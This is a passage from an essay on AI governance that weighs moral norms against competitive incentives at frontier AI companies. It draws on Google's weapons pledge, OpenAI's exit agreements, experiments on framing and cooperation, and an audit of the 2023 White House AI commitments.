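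Two other findings bear on AI. Clear and specific norms seem to be more effective than ambiguous ones, and writing a norm into formal rules, as Anthropic tried to do with its Responsible Scaling Policy, helps people agree on what counts as a breach. Norms against bodily harm to innocent people also spread easily across countries, especially when only a few steps separate the act from the injury. A warning about superintelligence concerns bodily harm on the largest scale, but many disputed steps lie between a training run and anyone's death, so the warning is at a disadvantage against a campaign that can show photographs of wounded children.

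Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest looking for excuses as a way to detect a norm without assuming that people obey it. American officials showed that they recognised a norm against land mines when they explained why they still needed them in Korea, since without the norm they would have had nothing to explain.

### From a claim to a decision

A moral claim changes a company's decisions most directly by convincing the people in charge, since nobody then has to force them. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a few months of very fast progress had convinced him that companies must improve their models more slowly. But he acts on his own view of the facts. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes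 that careful companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. A critic who wants Anthropic to stop therefore has to persuade him that the company cannot build AI safely, since telling him that safety matters would achieve little.

Employees can refuse work, organise or resign. Their power depends on how hard they are to replace and on whether they can find one another. Both can change within a few years, as they did for Google's staff.

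Customers can leave too. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on contracts that let it use AI for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and OpenAI accepted after publicly supporting Anthropic's limits. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that customers boycotted ChatGPT, employees dissented and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Because customers and staff acted at the same time, it's hard to tell which group prompted his response.

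Customers also reward companies for a reputation for safety. Kahn's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* describes how such a reputation helped Anthropic win large business clients. But a bank or an insurer may care more about whether a model follows instructions and protects confidential information than about risks to humanity, so customer demand favours some safety practices over others.

Journalists can do little to penalize a company themselves, but they bring findings to people who can. They also make it harder for a company to tell its staff one thing and the public another.

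Courts can compel a company to act only where it has a legal duty, and much then depends on how that duty is worded. Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon uses the phrase "should not be used for" about domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Beatrice Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. A company that takes a stand may also lose in court. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the department labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered military contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic sued, and in April 2026 a federal court denied its motion to lift the label.

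A legislator can turn a norm into law or demand answers in public. In July, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) sent AI companies a letter about their Defense Department contracts. In the letter, Warren cites an analysis by the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The group asserts in the title that OpenAI's contract fails to protect the limits OpenAI claims for it. Her citation can make the group's finding much harder to ignore, even though one senator can't rewrite a contract.

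### Recruits and the race to the top

Amodei's account of hiring is the most detailed description by a company head of how a norm might spread from one company to its rivals. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people and that many joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When such a candidate accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become "much more interested in X". He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

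In this strategy, which he calls the race to the top, a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition then pushes others to adopt it. Rivals only have to want to hire the same people, whether or not they agree that X is right. In Bicchieri's terms, each candidate tells a rival what outsiders expect of it and penalizes it slightly for falling short.

The mechanism works only if outsiders can see X and a rival would rather adopt it than lose the candidates. Rivals can also respond without adopting X. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, found that Anthropic's rivals were trying to keep their best researchers with enormous pay and strict non-compete terms. Pay may also weaken the signal at Anthropic. Eastern Eye, citing Axios, reports that Amodei worries some recruits now come for the pay rather than the mission. Those recruits cannot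 tell the company that lost them that X was the reason.

Candidates might also name X because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that someone who needs to seem a good cultural fit has a reason to praise the company's practices, and that rivals may then overestimate how much X matters to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good. Amodei concedes that the race to the top works best for the leading company and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz's main objection is that pulling rivals up to Anthropic's standard, which he considers woefully inadequate, isn't worth the extra speed. He adds that Amodei believes a company can exert some of this influence from second place, which weakens the case for being first.

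The evidence for the mechanism is thin. Amodei has seen more of these conversations than almost anyone, but he has an obvious interest in the conclusion, and in this account he names neither a practice nor a company that copied it. Several companies have similar safety policies, but Dubach argues in *Two Anthropics* that pressure from regulators could have led them all to adopt these. Better evidence would be a practice that a rival adopted soon after losing candidates over it, with no new law or scandal in between.

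### Google's pledge on weapons

The news site Gizmodo revealed Google's part in Project Maven in March 2018. By early April, more than 3,100 employees had signed the letter, according to a New York Times report excerpted by CNAS, a Washington think tank. The total later passed 4,000. Google at first disputed the breach. *'The business of war'*, published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reports that Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended the contract at a staff meeting and that the company called the work "non-offensive".

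Pressure on Google grew in May, when Fortune (2018) relayed Gizmodo's report that about a dozen employees were resigning in protest. Kelleher (2018) later wrote of dozens in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Asaro and other academics outside the company published a statement of support. Around the end of the month, Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

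On 7 June Google published a set of AI principles. It promised not to design or deploy weapons, or other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury". It also ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". The announcement doesn't mention the protest, but it came about two months after the letter became public and partly met both demands. Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, told customers that the company would forgo certain government contracts because of the principles.

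The pledge was narrower than the staff had asked for. They wanted Google never to build "warfare technology", but Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and much else. It also stated a "willingness to adapt" its approach over time.

The pledge stood for more than six and a half years. Tiku and De Vynck (2025), in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, found it still online on 30 January 2025. Google removed it on 4 February, two weeks after Donald Trump returned to office and quickly rescinded his predecessor's order on AI safety. Google's announcement, *Responsible AI*, justifies the new principles by citing global competition for leadership in AI, the belief that democracies should lead in AI, and the spread of AI as a general-purpose technology. The new principles require Google to weigh benefits against risks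 and to follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It is much harder to detect when a company breaks a promise to weigh benefits against risks than when it breaks a promise not to build weapons.

The announcement doesn't mention the weapons pledge either. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, a company that felt bound by the norm would have explained why it was abandoning that norm. Google may have stayed silent because it no longer felt a need to justify itself, or because it hoped few people would notice.

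A second protest in 2026 allows an unusually close comparison with 2018, because the company, chief executive and main demand were much the same. On 27 April, more than 600 employees asked Pichai to reject a deal to put Google's AI on classified military networks, according to The News International's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed within hours, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. By early May, about a thousand people had signed the letter, a quarter of the 2018 total.

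The agreement allows any lawful use. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent it, wrote that Google "can't veto usage" and had committed to modifying safety filters at the government's request. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, read the terms the same way. Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

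### OpenAI's exit terms

On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox described an agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. It barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Willison (2024) quotes Piper's estimate that this equity was probably worth millions of dollars to each of them.

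Altman conceded the point the next day. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the provision "should never have been something we had". He also claimed that he hadn't known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019, according to Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*.

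Four days after the apology, Vox published leaked company documents. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* treats them as a sign that Altman did know, because he and other senior executives had signed papers that gave OpenAI this power. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause, but it made his account harder to believe. OpenAI then removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former employees from them, unless the promise was mutual.

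OpenAI had kept the provision for about five years and gave it up within a week of the first report, so exposure is by far the most likely cause. The change seems to have held. Jacob Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI when he denounced the company in September 2026. Under the terms that Piper described, a former employee could have lost a fortune for that. The change corrected an injustice to some well-paid engineers, and it also reduced the financial risk for people with inside knowledge who want to raise any other complaint about the company.

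### Why one change lasted longer

The wording of the two standards explains part of the difference. Anyone could read OpenAI's exit agreement and see whether it threatened an employee's equity. Google's pledge depended on whether a technology's "principal purpose" was to cause injury, and even Maven, which analysed images, arguably fell outside it. The test became weaker still once Google's main product was a general-purpose model, because injury is not the principal purpose of such a model. Google might have been able to sign the 2026 agreement with the old pledge still in place.

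People also disagreed much more about whether Google was doing anything wrong. Nobody at OpenAI publicly defended taking earned pay away from critics, and Altman's apology accepted that the company shouldn't do it. Google's leaders answered the case against military work with their own moral claim, that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help them protect national security. The danger was also open to dispute. One DeepMind researcher who opposed the 2026 deal told Beatrice Nolan that current language models are too slow and too large to run on a drone. He was worried about surveillance now and about the precedent the contract would set for more capable systems later.

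The two standards also differ in who can detect a breach. Every departing OpenAI employee sees the exit papers and has a financial reason to object to them. As The Next Web explains, the Pentagon's classified networks aren't connected to Google's systems, so Google can't see what its models do there. Its employees therefore can't learn of a breach and protest it, and outsiders have even less chance of doing so.

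Google's staff had also lost much of their power to pressure the company. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Beatrice Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' position, and that after 2018 Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Some staff hadn't heard of the 2026 letter. Resignations can also weaken a movement, because the people who care most about a promise are often the first to leave, and their replacements didn't campaign for it.

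The market around Google also changed. By May 2026, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted terms similar to Google's, and Anthropic had suffered for refusing them. If a Google executive was willing to keep to the old norm as long as others did, that executive no longer had reason to expect that they would. OpenAI's exit terms never depended on rivals in this way, because OpenAI loses no contract by letting former employees speak, even if every competitor silences its own.

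Finally, Google could undo its promise by editing a web page, but OpenAI had released people from a contract and would need their agreement to bind them again. It could still write new terms for future employees, but they would know what happened last time, and any of them could show the terms to a journalist.

These differences make OpenAI's change look more likely to last than Google's weapons pledge. But OpenAI gave up far less, and its change was only two and a half years old in December 2026. Google's pledge was also still in force at that age.

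## How talk of incentives and talk of duty affect each other

A Google executive who is asked about the 2026 Pentagon agreement can answer that OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms. The answer helps explain what Google did, but people often give such answers as excuses too. If enough people accept the excuse, they may come to expect bad conduct and stop resisting it. Several years earlier, scientists argued about whether such explanations excuse bad conduct in their own profession.

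### Incentives as an excuse

In *No, it's not The Incentives—it's you* (October 2018), the neuroscientist Tal Yarkoni attacked a habit he saw spreading among researchers. When someone pointed out a bad practice, such as p-hacking (trying many analyses and reporting the one that gives a publishable result), someone else would reply that those are the incentives, and the conversation would move on. Yarkoni accepts that science rewards bad conduct but denies that this justifies knowingly taking part in it.

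Yarkoni gives nine reasons for rejecting incentives as an excuse, and the best is that the excuse would also cover fraud. The Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel, who fabricated data for more than 50 publications, blamed the pressure "to score, to publish". Yarkoni had never heard a colleague accept this, though the same colleagues cited incentives for their own smaller offences. They worked under much the same pressure as Stapel without inventing data, so the pressure can't be irresistible.

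Yarkoni also thinks people exaggerate what they would lose by behaving well. He suggests that cutting corners might raise a young researcher's chance of a permanent post from 7 percent to 11 percent, not from 3 to 80. He doesn't believe researchers who plan to reform once they are secure, either. At least half a dozen had told him they would do better after promotion, but as far as he knew, none had meaningfully done so. Their reason for waiting changed from needing tenure to needing jobs for their students.

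Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student and later an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, answered Yarkoni point by point in *Tal Yarkoni*, a LessWrong discussion. He agreed about the people who postpone reform but rejected most of the rest. He predicted that if 100 new doctoral students resolved never to follow a bad incentive, perhaps two would become professors. He was unsure how many would become professors without the resolution, but thought it would make success about ten times less likely. Shah had no data for this guess, nor did Yarkoni for his figures of 7 and 11 percent.

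Shah argued that a bad practice can spread even if hardly anyone chooses it. He estimated that about 1 percent of academics deliberately further their careers at the expense of science. Others imitate successful colleagues and then convince themselves that the practice is necessary. Yarkoni criticizes knowing misconduct, so his argument doesn't apply to people who pick up the habit this way. Shah added that there are too many bad incentives for anyone to resist them all, so he recommended conforming to most and resisting in a few chosen areas.

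Carl Shulman, who developed the race model with Armstrong and colleagues, defended Yarkoni. He argued that a career without questionable methods was possible, because surveys showed that a substantial minority of researchers in the affected fields didn't use them. He added that by 2018 everyone knew how much worthless research these methods produced, and that those who carried on were disproportionately tenured. They had their reputations, some grants and some speaking fees at stake, but not their jobs. Shah replied that he felt the most pressure to publish because the undergraduates he worked with needed a paper to get into graduate school, and he wondered whether tenured professors were in a similar position. He also asked what punishment would achieve if researchers really did have to use bad methods to stay in the field, since it would then fall on everyone and improve nothing.

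Shulman's argument fits the heads of AI companies better than it fits most scientists. They have signed a public statement about extinction, so they can't claim to be unaware of the risk. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Samuel Marks of Anthropic as saying that "in general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Seniority doesn't always bring job security, as Sam Altman's brief dismissal showed, but Anthropic's founders have something close to tenure because they control a majority of the votes on most matters outside board elections. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion was generally willing to forgive people for following incentives, but made exceptions for institutions that seek the truth and those "directly responsible for handling highly dangerous technologies".

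In *Incentives are for losers*, a later essay that credits Yarkoni, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni writes that saying people do what they are rewarded for is nearly a tautology. He objects to its suggestion that obeying a reward is normal and refusing is impossible, and compares it to "I was just following orders". He would still fix bad incentives where possible, but he doubts that any system of rewards stays uncorrupted for long, so he puts his hope in people with the courage to resist.

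A reader of Yarkoni's essay objected that an appeal to conscience may persuade one person, but a large population rarely improves unless its circumstances change. This objection is stronger for science, which has millions of researchers, than for frontier AI, where a few dozen people make the largest decisions and persuading five of them could matter a great deal.

### What "any rival would do the same" proves

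An excuse not only explains bad conduct but removes the blame for it, while mitigation only reduces the blame. Yarkoni asks for less than his title suggests. In replies to readers, he says that people should take "some (not all)" of the responsibility, and he agrees with a reader who compares bad research practice to speeding, where a driver may have a good reason to speed but still has to accept the ticket.

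When a company says "any rival would do the same," it may mean that refusing would be very hard. If so, the harder refusing would be, the less blame the company deserves. A company that would go bankrupt if it refused has a better defense than one that would grow more slowly. The claim about rivals also has to be true, and one counterexample weakens it. For example, Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms when its competitors accepted them.

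Citing the race as an excuse can also mean that refusing would be useless, since somebody else would build the same system. This is a claim about consequences, and its strength depends on how much danger one more company adds. Suppose each racing company brings a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, independent of the others. A second company then raises the total from 30 percent to 51 percent, so "it would have happened anyway" is false in a large share of cases. The excuse is much stronger if the danger is the same however many companies race. An executive who uses it therefore needs evidence about how the danger changes with the number of companies. Whether fear can stop a race already under way depends on the same relationship.

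Someone who causes harm is still partly to blame even if someone else would have done the same. A getaway driver isn't innocent because the gang had another driver available. Each of five companies may be right that the other four would have gone ahead, yet together the five caused the result. It would be odd to say that nobody is to blame, since any of them could have helped make an agreement possible.

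The plea has another weakness when a company chose to enter the race. English criminal law denies the defence of duress to someone who voluntarily joined a gang and should have foreseen its threats. Several frontier AI companies are in a similar position. TIME's profile of Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, counts his company as at least the third, after OpenAI and Anthropic, founded by insiders who believed they could build superintelligence more safely than irresponsible competitors. The race sped up with each new entrant. Every founder could sincerely point to a less careful rival, and each new company then gave the others another competitor to cite.

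Founders can answer that they expected to make the race safer, not just to win it. That is a respectable defence, but it differs from saying that they had no choice, and it holds only if the company has made its rivals more careful.

### Whether predicting selfishness produces it

Yarkoni's eighth reason is that complaints about incentives probably make things worse by "constantly (and incorrectly) reminding everyone" how powerful incentives are. Shah thought this made no sense, because people can hardly fix a problem before they all know it exists. Psychologists and economists have tested parts of Yarkoni's claim.

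In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had Stanford students play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Dormitory advisers had nominated the students as especially likely to cooperate or to defect. Some pairs were told they were playing the Community Game and others the Wall Street Game, but the rules and payoffs were identical. In the first round, about two thirds of the Community players cooperated, compared with about one third of the Wall Street players, and a gap remained in later rounds. The advisers' nominations did not predict the students' choices. A second experiment, with Israeli trainee pilots as players and their instructors as forecasters, gave a similar result.

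The samples were small, but Tore Ellingsen and colleagues found the effect again in *Social Framing Effects* (2012), using the names Community Game and Stock Market Game. The effect disappeared when only one of the two players had a choice to make, though it should have remained if the word "community" made people kinder. It also disappeared when one player moved first and the other could see the move. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that the name changes what players expect of each other, and that many will cooperate if they expect cooperation.

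In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan asked whether long exposure to a theory of self-interest has a similar effect. Students at Cornell University met their partners and then played a prisoner's dilemma with them for money. In one version, students could make unenforced promises to cooperate before each chose in private. The table shows the share who defected.

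| | Economics majors | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| All games | 60.4% | 38.8% |
| Promises allowed | 28.6% | 25.9% |
| Promises not allowed | 71.8% | 47.3% |

Economics may attract selfish people, but Frank and colleagues offered two pieces of evidence that studying it also affects how selfish students are. In the games without promises, defection among non-economics students fell from about 54 percent in the first two years of university to 40 percent in the last two, while among economics majors it fell only from 74 to 70 percent. They also surveyed students at the start and end of a term about things like returning a lost envelope of cash. Students taught by an economist who specialised in game theory became more cynical, on the whole, than those in an astronomy class.

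Later studies cast doubt on the claim that training in economics makes people more selfish. Anthony Yezer, Robert Goldfarb and Paul Poppen (1996) left stamped envelopes containing $10 in university classrooms. Students returned 56 percent of those left in economics classes and 31 percent of those left in other classes, which suggests that answers in surveys and games are a poor guide to conduct. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier (2003) studied records of voluntary donations by students at the University of Zurich and found that economics teaching did not make students less generous, since the difference was present from the start of their studies. Daniele Girardi and colleagues, in *Does Studying Economics Make You Selfish?*, followed students through several courses and found no clear effect on their selfishness or on how selfish they thought others were. Selection now looks like the better explanation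 for most of the gap.

The most striking result at Cornell may be that an unenforceable promise almost closed the gap between the two groups (middle row of the table). People who defect when they expect their partner to defect will often cooperate once that partner has promised, face to face, to do so too.

They may also overestimate how self-interested other people are. In 1998 Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner asked students whether they would give blood. Sixty-three percent said they would do it for free and 73 percent for $15, a difference that could be due to chance. The students guessed that only 32 percent of their peers would do it for free and 62 percent for $15. A larger replication with a more varied sample gave nearly the same result. The students may have been partly wrong about themselves, since only about 3 percent of people actually donate. But they clearly thought money would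 influence other people more than it would influence them.

A real penalty can also change how people understand a duty. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. When parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the child. After four weeks, six of the centres began to charge 10 shekels, about $3, to parents who were at least ten minutes late. Lateness in those centres rose over the following weeks to about twice its earlier level and stayed there after the centres dropped the fine. The other four centres saw no such change.

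The usual interpretation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting and now felt that they were buying a service. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested that parents hadn't known what would happen if they were often late, and the fine taught them that the worst consequence was $3. In that case, parents had learned that the centre was lenient rather than lost a moral motive. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it covers ten centres in one city with a very small fine. Incentives usually work when they are big enough. In the same economists' companion study, *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, students answered fewer test questions correctly for a tiny payment than for none, but more for a larger one.

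The students were playing for a few dollars and the parents were each deciding about one afternoon; none of them was running a company. A board considering a $10 billion training run will have lawyers and forecasts, and it can't be expected to change its mind because somebody has renamed the industry. Evidence from employees is mixed. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal (2014) had 128 employees of a large bank report their own coin tosses, with money for the right result. Those who had just answered questions about their work reported 58 percent winning tosses, compared with 52 percent for those asked about leisure. Other researchers repeated the test with bankers in other regions and didn't find the effect.

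We can therefore infer little about frontier AI companies from the size of these effects. The mechanism that Ellingsen and colleagues identified is more likely to apply to them. It works when people's best choice depends on what they expect others to do, and companies that share a serious risk of catastrophe may be in that position. Their payoffs are also far less certain than those in an experiment, so beliefs can influence their choices more. Their leaders know one another and hear one another's public statements. Pressure from investors works against the mechanism, because investors can punish a company for trusting a rival that then races.

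### Resignation and race rhetoric

In *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, an interview for TIME (Booth, 2026), Jacob Coxon described something like a self-fulfilling prediction inside the companies. He said he talked to many colleagues before leaving Anthropic, and they broadly agreed that the industry's course carried significant risks. They stayed because of "this atmosphere of almost resignation". They had accepted that the race was happening, and thought the best they could do was concentrate on making their own work as safe as possible.

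This may be quite reasonable for a single employee, since leaving will not stop a training run and staying may prevent an accident. But if hundreds of people reason this way, the company never finds out how many of them would support a slowdown. Marks says that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down". If so, some of what looks like unavoidable competitive pressure is the result of employees waiting for one another to act.

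Coxon is a single witness who had just quit, and the colleagues who stayed might describe themselves differently. Some may have stayed because they judged that a careful company at the frontier does more good than harm, not because they were resigned to a race. By his account, more people at OpenAI were there just for the money or hadn't thought about the stakes, and a change in expectations would have little effect on them. At minimum, he demands that the leading companies agree not to accelerate recursive self-improvement. Such an agreement would give employees who are resigned to a race a reason to expect something else.

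Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at the University of Cambridge, has studied the same problem between states. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), he and Stephen Cave distinguished the dangers of an actual AI race from the dangers of describing AI as a race. Even if nobody has started to race, the description can do damage by making caution look like defeat, discouraging cooperation, and giving the other side reason to believe it must hurry. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh applied this to the United States and China. He found little evidence that China's government had committed to a sprint for superintelligence, and warned that Americans who acted as though it had might cause one.

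Race models allow for this effect, because talk that increases enmity reduces how much safety a leader can maintain and still stay ahead. It is harder to show that this has happened, because rhetoric and real competition grow together and each can cause the other. When Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025, it cited global competition for leadership in AI. The company may have believed this and acted on it, or it may have wanted the contracts and chosen the most acceptable reason. In the second case, the rhetoric probably made the decision easier to defend but did not cause it.

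### The cost of ignoring incentives

Reformers who stopped mentioning incentives, as Yarkoni half seriously suggests, would have trouble telling which promises a company is likely to keep. OpenAI dedicated 20 percent of its computing power to aligning superintelligence, the job of a team led by Jan Leike. Leike left in May 2024 and accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. According to a TIME profile, he wrote that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed.

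Anyone who asked what else OpenAI could do with the chips it had promised Leike's researchers would have seen why the promise was hard to keep. Chips lent to the researchers could not be used to train or run products, and the promise set no penalty for falling short. In August 2024 Altman said that OpenAI would give at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". This promise was different because work on the safety of current products could count towards it. Trusting the good faith of the people who made the first promise did not protect against the pressure on them.

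Talk of incentives is useful when it identifies a rule, the people who wrote it, and a change that would help, rather than just blaming the system. In a comment under Yarkoni's essay, a junior researcher complained that the guidelines reviewers use to score fellowship applications gave no credit for sharing data, even though funders publicly urged scientists to do so. Publication counts and journal prestige made up 50 to 85 percent of the score. The researcher shared data anyway. Benton's complaint about competition is useful in the same way, since he follows it with demands for disclosure and outside assessors.

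### When a norm changes the payoffs

Incentives can also change how people receive a moral argument. Sceptics often dismiss warnings from AI companies as advertising, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Coxon wrote that his colleagues' fear "is not a marketing stunt", and he could say so more credibly than a serving executive. He told Mills that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His remaining stake in OpenAI gave him, if anything, a reason to keep quiet. Giving up the shares removes one reason to think him insincere, though it doesn't make his forecast correct.

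Norms, in turn, can become incentives. A company that breaks one may lose customers, face a new law or, as in Amodei's account of hiring, find it harder to recruit. The simplest race game shows how large these losses must be to deter racing. If there is no danger of catastrophe, a company gains 4 by racing when its rival holds back and 2 when its rival races. Suppose every company that races loses x in customers, staff and legal penalties.

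- If x is below 2, both companies still race.
- If x is between 2 and 4, the predicted result is that one races and the other holds back.
- If x is above 4, both hold back.

The penalty x can come from several sources, which add together. A boycott worth 1.5, recruiting trouble worth 1 and a fine of 2 would together stop the race, though none would alone. A moral campaign that seems to have failed because it imposed only a small penalty on a company may still supply part of the total needed.

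The penalties also have to reach every competitor. Suppose Company A has idealistic staff and careful customers and would face a penalty of 4.5 for racing, while Company B would face none. A holds back and gets 2, while B races and gets 10. If A's staff and customers hadn't cared, both companies would have raced and received 4 each. The norm halves A's payoff, which its investors would notice, and B still races. In a more realistic game, one racer might be less dangerous than two, so the norm could still do some good.

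Law is the usual remedy because it can bind companies whose staff and customers don't care, at least within one country. A legislature has to decide what counts as a breach, which is a question about duty, and how large the penalty should be, which depends on how much a company gains from the breach. The parents in Haifa show the risk of setting the penalty too low. If a company can earn billions by skipping a safety test and the fine is a few million, its managers may pay it as a cost of business, and employees who once objected to skipping the test may find it harder to say why.

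## Testing both arguments against companies' voluntary commitments

Google's weapons pledge and OpenAI's exit terms are only two cases, and someone who wanted a different conclusion could choose two others. Even Google's pledge alone can support either argument, since it stood for six and a half years, as if norms bound the company, before Google dropped it, as if the company followed incentives. A fair test needs stricter rules about what counts as evidence.

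### The rules for a fair test

A forecast about a company's conduct is good evidence for the view behind it if it meets four conditions:

- The forecaster made it before the event, and there is a date to prove it.
- It names an act that an outsider can observe. "Companies will neglect safety" fails, because people can argue forever about what neglect is. "The company will release its next model without publishing the test results" passes.
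- The rival view expects something different.
- Nobody chose it because it came true. The tester has to settle on a set of forecasts first and then count the misses as well as the hits.

Few forecasts about AI companies are good tests of the two arguments. In July 2024, proponents of the selection argument predicted that companies would abandon their Responsible Scaling Policies once these became inconvenient. The forecast is dated, and a believer in norms would have disagreed with it. But "inconvenient" is vague, and people may remember the forecast mainly because of what has happened since.

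Public promises let a tester avoid picking only the memorable cases. Each promise has a date, a text and a list of signatories that exists before anyone knows who will comply, so the tester can check every signatory and every promise. The tester also has to look at how much keeping each promise hurts the company's business. A norm-based view predicts that a company will keep its promise even when doing so badly hurts its business. A purely incentive-based view predicts that the company will keep it only while that does less harm than breaking it. Both views predict that companies will keep promises that do them little harm, so those cases don't help a tester decide between the views.

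Cost here is relative to the penalty for breaking a promise. A promise that takes $50 million a year to keep is cheap if breaking it would lose a customer worth $1 billion. If the incentive view is right, companies will therefore keep some expensive promises in public and break them where nobody can see. To refute this view, a critic would need to find a company that kept a promise at a loss when no one could have noticed or punished a breach, and outsiders can rarely observe such a case.

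The norm-based view can also explain why a company breaks a promise. Bicchieri's norm followers cooperate only while they expect enough others to do the same, so a company that drops a costly promise after its rivals have dropped theirs may have been following a norm all along. Timing helps to test this explanation, because the first company to drop the promise can justify doing so only by what it expected its rivals to do.

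### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments on AI safety, security and public trust. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked what all 16 had done by the end of 2024.

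The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their original wording. For each indicator, they looked for evidence in each company's own publications, such as blog posts, research papers and model cards (documents that describe a model's abilities and tests), and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

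OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 percent. Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. Apple came last with 13 percent, and the average was 53 percent. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model. The companies averaged 17 percent on this commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

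Wang and colleagues didn't estimate what each promise would cost to keep, so comparing cheap promises with costly ones takes some judgement. These are some of their results:

| Promised act | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join or set up a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses of its models | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
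| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Test its models for all the listed risks | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Part of the table fits the incentive view. The acts in the first three rows are easy for companies. Describing a model's abilities helps to sell it, and every company earned the point for a forum by joining a consortium at the US AI Safety Institute. Giving the government non-public information, testing for every listed danger and checking on one's own staff take more effort and attract few customers.

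But the last row doesn't fit, since public education is among the cheapest commitments and no company got credit for it. Bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, are also cheap for companies of this size, yet half of the companies scored zero on the commitment to offer them. The eight companies whose models produce images or sound averaged 84 percent on tools and standards for identifying AI-made content, which take substantial engineering work. Companies seem to have kept cheap commitments more often, but the pattern is weak.

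Secrecy may partly explain the low scores on weight security, since details of how a company guards its weights could help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could score zero on weight security and still have kept its promise. Some signatories also barely develop models of their own, so they had little to guard. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to earn two of the three points, so secrecy is a weak excuse for disclosing nothing.

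Scoring companies on what they disclose can also make them look better than they are. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, even though Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI earned full marks for bug bounties, although a few months before the cut-off date the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had complained in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that its programme excluded problems with its models. OpenAI may have widened the programme since then, or the assessors may have interpreted a vague promise differently. Stein-Perlman thought the promise was worded so loosely that a bounty programme with many exclusions arguably complied.

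Transformer also reports a whistleblower's account of how OpenAI tested GPT-4o in 2024. The company rushed the tests through in a week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. "We basically failed at the process," the whistleblower said. A method that relies on what companies publish will often give a rushed test the same point as a careful one.

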